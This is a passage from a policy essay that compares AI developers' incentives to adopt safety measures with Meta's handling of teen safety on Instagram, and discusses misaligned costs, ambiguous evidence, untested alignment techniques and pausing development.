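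A large enough AI catastrophe would also hurt the developer, whereas strangers' messages to teenagers did little direct harm to Meta's executives. Nobody at an AI company wants to lose control of its own system. This gives the developer more reason to adopt safety measures, though perhaps not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm, including 1,000 to the developer. A measure that makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely is worth 10,000 units to the world and 10 to the developer. If the measure costs 50 units, a developer that considers only its own losses will turn it down.

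Demand for safety measures may also come too late. Meta's own surveys showed that many teenagers had received unwanted sexual advances, but the company still put off private accounts. The evidence about advanced AI may stay ambiguous for longer. Shlegeris expects it to be confusing enough that developers can partly discredit the concerns even as their systems become more capable. Courts are a poor remedy because they usually act after people have been hurt. Research that produces clear evidence of danger is therefore more valuable for AI than it would have been at Instagram, where the company had much of the evidence but lacked a reason to act on it.

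The analogy is weakest on whether a remedy exists. Instagram could have changed a default in 2020 and been reasonably confident of the result. No one can test an alignment technique on a system that doesn't exist yet, and the failures of narrow training are a reason not to assume that today's methods will work on future systems. For those systems, more demand for safety measures without better techniques could produce measures that reassure regulators but do little to improve safety.

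A developer without a reliable alignment technique can still delay training or releasing the system, but that is the only measure left. Delay needs no scientific breakthrough, but it is expensive, and competitors may carry on. Leike expects that if alignment research can't keep up with AI's capabilities, developers will have to slow down or pause, and that coordinating this would be very difficult. People who are more pessimistic about finding reliable techniques should therefore care more about demand for safety, because a pause depends on it almost entirely.
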